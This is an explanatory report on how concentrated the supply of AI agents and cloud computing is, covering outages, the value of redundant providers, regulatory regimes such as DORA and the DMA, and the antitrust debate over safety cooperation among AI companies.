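Three companies supply most of the world's AI agents, and two supply most of Britain's cloud computing, the rented computers on which much AI software runs. A fault or a decision at one supplier can therefore affect thousands of businesses at once. Competition authorities worry that customers cannot easily leave such suppliers, and financial regulators worry about what happens when one fails. Both have begun to impose rules on suppliers without accusing them of wrongdoing.

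### How concentrated the supply is

According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. The authority uses the term broadly and includes assistants such as ChatGPT. Even if the three companies were equal in size, they alone would add

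3 × 28² = 2,352

to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well above the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market.

The 84% is an estimate by the research company Sensor Tower, and measures differ on how far ahead OpenAI is. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports Sensor Tower data giving ChatGPT less than half of the market, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together 89% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps. But according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), 76.85% of the visits that websites got from chatbots in April 2026 came from ChatGPT, and only 9% from Gemini. Statcounter counts people who follow a link, so it misses someone who uses Claude to write software all day. Such figures are also a poor guide to how much businesses depend on each model, because a shop's pricing agent can call a model thousands of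 times a day without anyone opening an app.

The best official figures on cloud computing come from the CMA's market investigation in Britain. TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market* reports that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each have 30–40% of the market. Two shares of 30% bring the index to at least 1,800, however the rest of the market is divided. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* puts the market at £10.5 billion.

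Market shares for agents understate how much those agents depend on a few providers' models. Perplexity competes with OpenAI and Anthropic but also uses their models, and Amazon's shopping assistant uses Claude alongside Amazon's own models.

The same few clouds also distribute the leading models. In the French comparison of June 2026, customers could rent GPT-5 from Amazon and Microsoft, Claude from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Gemini only from Google. Two French clouds, Scaleway and OVH, offered none of the three.

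### What the French authority found and recommended

France's Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in January 2026 on its own initiative and received about 40 contributions. It did not examine whether any company had broken competition law. It found that a newcomer can launch an agent fairly easily by renting a model or downloading an open one, but that winning many users is hard. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones and Microsoft can build Copilot into Word and Excel, while a newcomer has to persuade people to change their habits.

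A developer that rents a model also depends on its supplier, which controls the model's quality, updates and price. If the model malfunctions, the developer cannot repair it. Open models reduce this dependence, but the authority doubts that they will always be good enough to compete.

A government may also force a supplier to cut off its customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it lifted the restriction a few weeks later. A developer in Paris whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model even if Anthropic's computers were working perfectly. This is the clearest evidence that depending on one country's suppliers is a practical risk, though it is a single episode.

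Many people and companies already use several agents, but the authority points out that replacing one with another can still be hard, because a company may have to retrain staff and reconnect its software, and a private user may lose past conversations. It suggests using several models to reduce dependence, and cites the French company Veolia, which reportedly uses almost every model on Amazon's Bedrock service. That protects Veolia if one AI company raises its prices, but not if Amazon's cloud fails.

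The opinion makes six non-binding recommendations. Authorities should first apply existing laws fully and prefer guidelines to new legislation. They should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers, and check whether users can really choose an agent other than the one built into their phone or office software. The European Commission should consider bringing the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for the largest digital platforms. The authority also wants companies to let users take their data to another agent, to make their services work with rivals' agents, and to develop open standards for shopping agents.

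These measures are mainly meant to strengthen competition, but some would also help in an emergency. A company that can move its data and instructions to another agent within an hour can keep working during an outage. However, a flaw in an open standard that every agent uses, such as a payment protocol, would affect them all.

### Two outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

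The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a supplier can cause widespread disruption without a dominant market share. The damage was large because important organisations used the product and all of them received the update at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000. The company has since released such updates in stages. A similar rule for AI companies would be useful, but each stage would have to last longer because a subtle change in a model's answers is harder to notice than a crash.

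A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission required Microsoft to give other security companies the same deep access to Windows as its own products. If that is right, a measure that protected competition also allowed a competitor's mistake to stop the whole computer. The Commission replied that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the agreement.

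The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia. AWS ran several copies of a program, so that if one failed the others could continue updating the internet address of one of its databases. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left the database with no address. Each copy worked as designed, so this was an emergent harm inside a single company.

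AWS restored the address in under three hours, but it took about 15 hours for all its services to recover, because many relied on the database. Snapchat, Signal and the apps of several British banks stopped working. So did Perplexity, although it can use models from several AI companies.

### What a second provider is worth

Suppose a company uses two AI providers and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down

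0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time. That is 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both providers run on the same cloud, which is down 0.5% of the time. Each provider's own faults must then stop it for about 0.5% of the remaining time to make the total 1%. The company loses both if the cloud fails, or if the cloud works and both providers fail separately:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.00503.

With even a small shared weakness, this is about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, which is 50 times as long as with independent outages.

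| Time the shared cloud is down | Time both providers are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| No shared cloud | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 44 |
| 1% | 1.00% | 88 |

In the 0.5% case, adding a third provider on the same cloud would save only about 13 minutes a year. A third provider on a separate cloud, also down 1% of the time, would cut yearly downtime from 44 hours to about 26 minutes. A company that rents both Claude and GPT-5 through Amazon would therefore gain more from a second cloud than from a third model. A company may not be able to tell whether its suppliers share a cloud, since AI companies often rent computers from several clouds and do not tell customers which one handles a request.

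The calculation also assumes that the second provider can take over. If a provider with half of all users fails and everyone switches, the others have to handle twice their normal traffic. Agents may also need different instructions for a different model, so a company should test the switch in advance. A backup helps less against wrong answers than against outages, because good models often make the same mistakes.

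### Rules that do not allege fault

The European Commission went further on cloud computing than the French authority could. In June 2026, it took the preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a designation that does not require an infringement (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*). Neither service meets the Act's thresholds for size, but the Commission pointed to the high cost of switching and said that AI tools had become a decisive factor in companies' choice of cloud. It made the designation final in December and gave the companies six months to comply, as Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports.

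Britain has been more cautious. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* took almost two years and ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider "strategic market status" for Microsoft and AWS, which would allow the CMA to set rules for each company. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue this for the time being (Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). It imposed no binding remedy on the cloud market and relied instead on voluntary commitments about the fees for moving data out of a cloud and about making clouds work together (Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*).

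Financial regulators aim instead to keep banks and insurers running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how many important institutions rely on the supplier, how much damage its failure would do and how easily customers could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list.

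The supervisors can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to a supplier's security or use of subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day. The supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier, but that threat is credible only if the banks can switch to another supplier.

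Britain's critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, gives regulators more direct power over suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can order a designated supplier to do something or stop doing something, and can ultimately restrict its work for financial firms. But the Treasury has to designate the supplier first. It had designated none by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to start with the cloud and AI companies that matter most to finance.

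There is no evidence yet that either regime has made outages rarer or shorter. The AWS outage happened a month before the first European designations, so it is not evidence against them. A decline in outages would be hard to attribute to supervision. If serious outages happen every two years on average, there is a 29% chance of one or none in five years even if supervision changes nothing. Regulators could learn more quickly from exercises in which banks switch suppliers and record how long it takes.

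### The case for and against more providers

More providers would limit how many customers one failure can affect. If a single company serves everyone and is down 1% of the time, all customers lose service at once for 88 hours a year. With ten equal and independent companies, the average customer still loses 88 hours, but the other nine services are usually available during an outage. The outages and the American order of June 2026 support this argument, although none of them shows how many providers would be enough.

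Other harms do not shrink with market share. If a model helps criminals break into hospital computers, it hardly matters whether its developer has 5% of the market or 50%. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of releasing such a model by mistake. With three developers, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%,

and with ten it is 18%. The 2% is invented, and newcomers might be more or less careful than the present leaders. But the example explains how the same policy could make outages less damaging and dangerous releases more likely.

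Smaller companies might also spend less on safety. If a good testing programme costs $200 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10% for one that takes in $2 billion. Supervisors would also have more companies to inspect, and each company might have fewer people who could answer their questions.

The fear of a race rests mainly on theory. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can finish sooner by neglecting safety. In their model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model assumes that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage, so it applies less well to companies that sell similar products for years. There is some direct evidence that developers respond to one another. OpenAI's safety framework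 of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But this clause is not evidence that a fourth or fifth competitor would make a difference.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Drivers wanted to pass, and the exhaust harmed other people. Airline passengers care about safety because they are themselves at risk, and American flying kept getting safer after the government opened the industry to competition in 1978. But the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers.

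By analogy, competition should encourage AI companies to prevent failures that customers notice, such as outages, more than harm to outsiders. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI companies. The effect of new competitors also depends on which part of the industry they enter. More cloud providers, or agents that can switch between models, would reduce dependence without adding another company that trains the most powerful models.

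### Antitrust relief for safety cooperation

The same disagreement became public in September 2026. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them slow development together. The requests seem to have varied, since the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a narrow waiver for safety talks.

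The Trump administration suspected the AI companies of trying to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The EU's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior US official was more open to cooperation, saying enforcers needed to hear more about the companies' plans before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

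American antitrust law could block an agreement between AI companies to delay their models for safety's sake, even if the danger is real. The National Society of Professional Engineers also cited safety when it forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

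The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. These experienced lawyers and economists were judging the law, so their answers are not evidence about what makes AI safer.

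The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. That would suit an agreement to share safety test results or warn one another about a flaw, since neither requires companies to discuss prices or release dates. A joint slowdown is harder to approve. It would give each company more time for testing without the fear of losing customers, but if the companies also delayed cheaper models, customers would keep paying higher prices. An authority would also need to watch companies outside the agreement, since a developer that did not slow down could gain those customers and still release a dangerous model.
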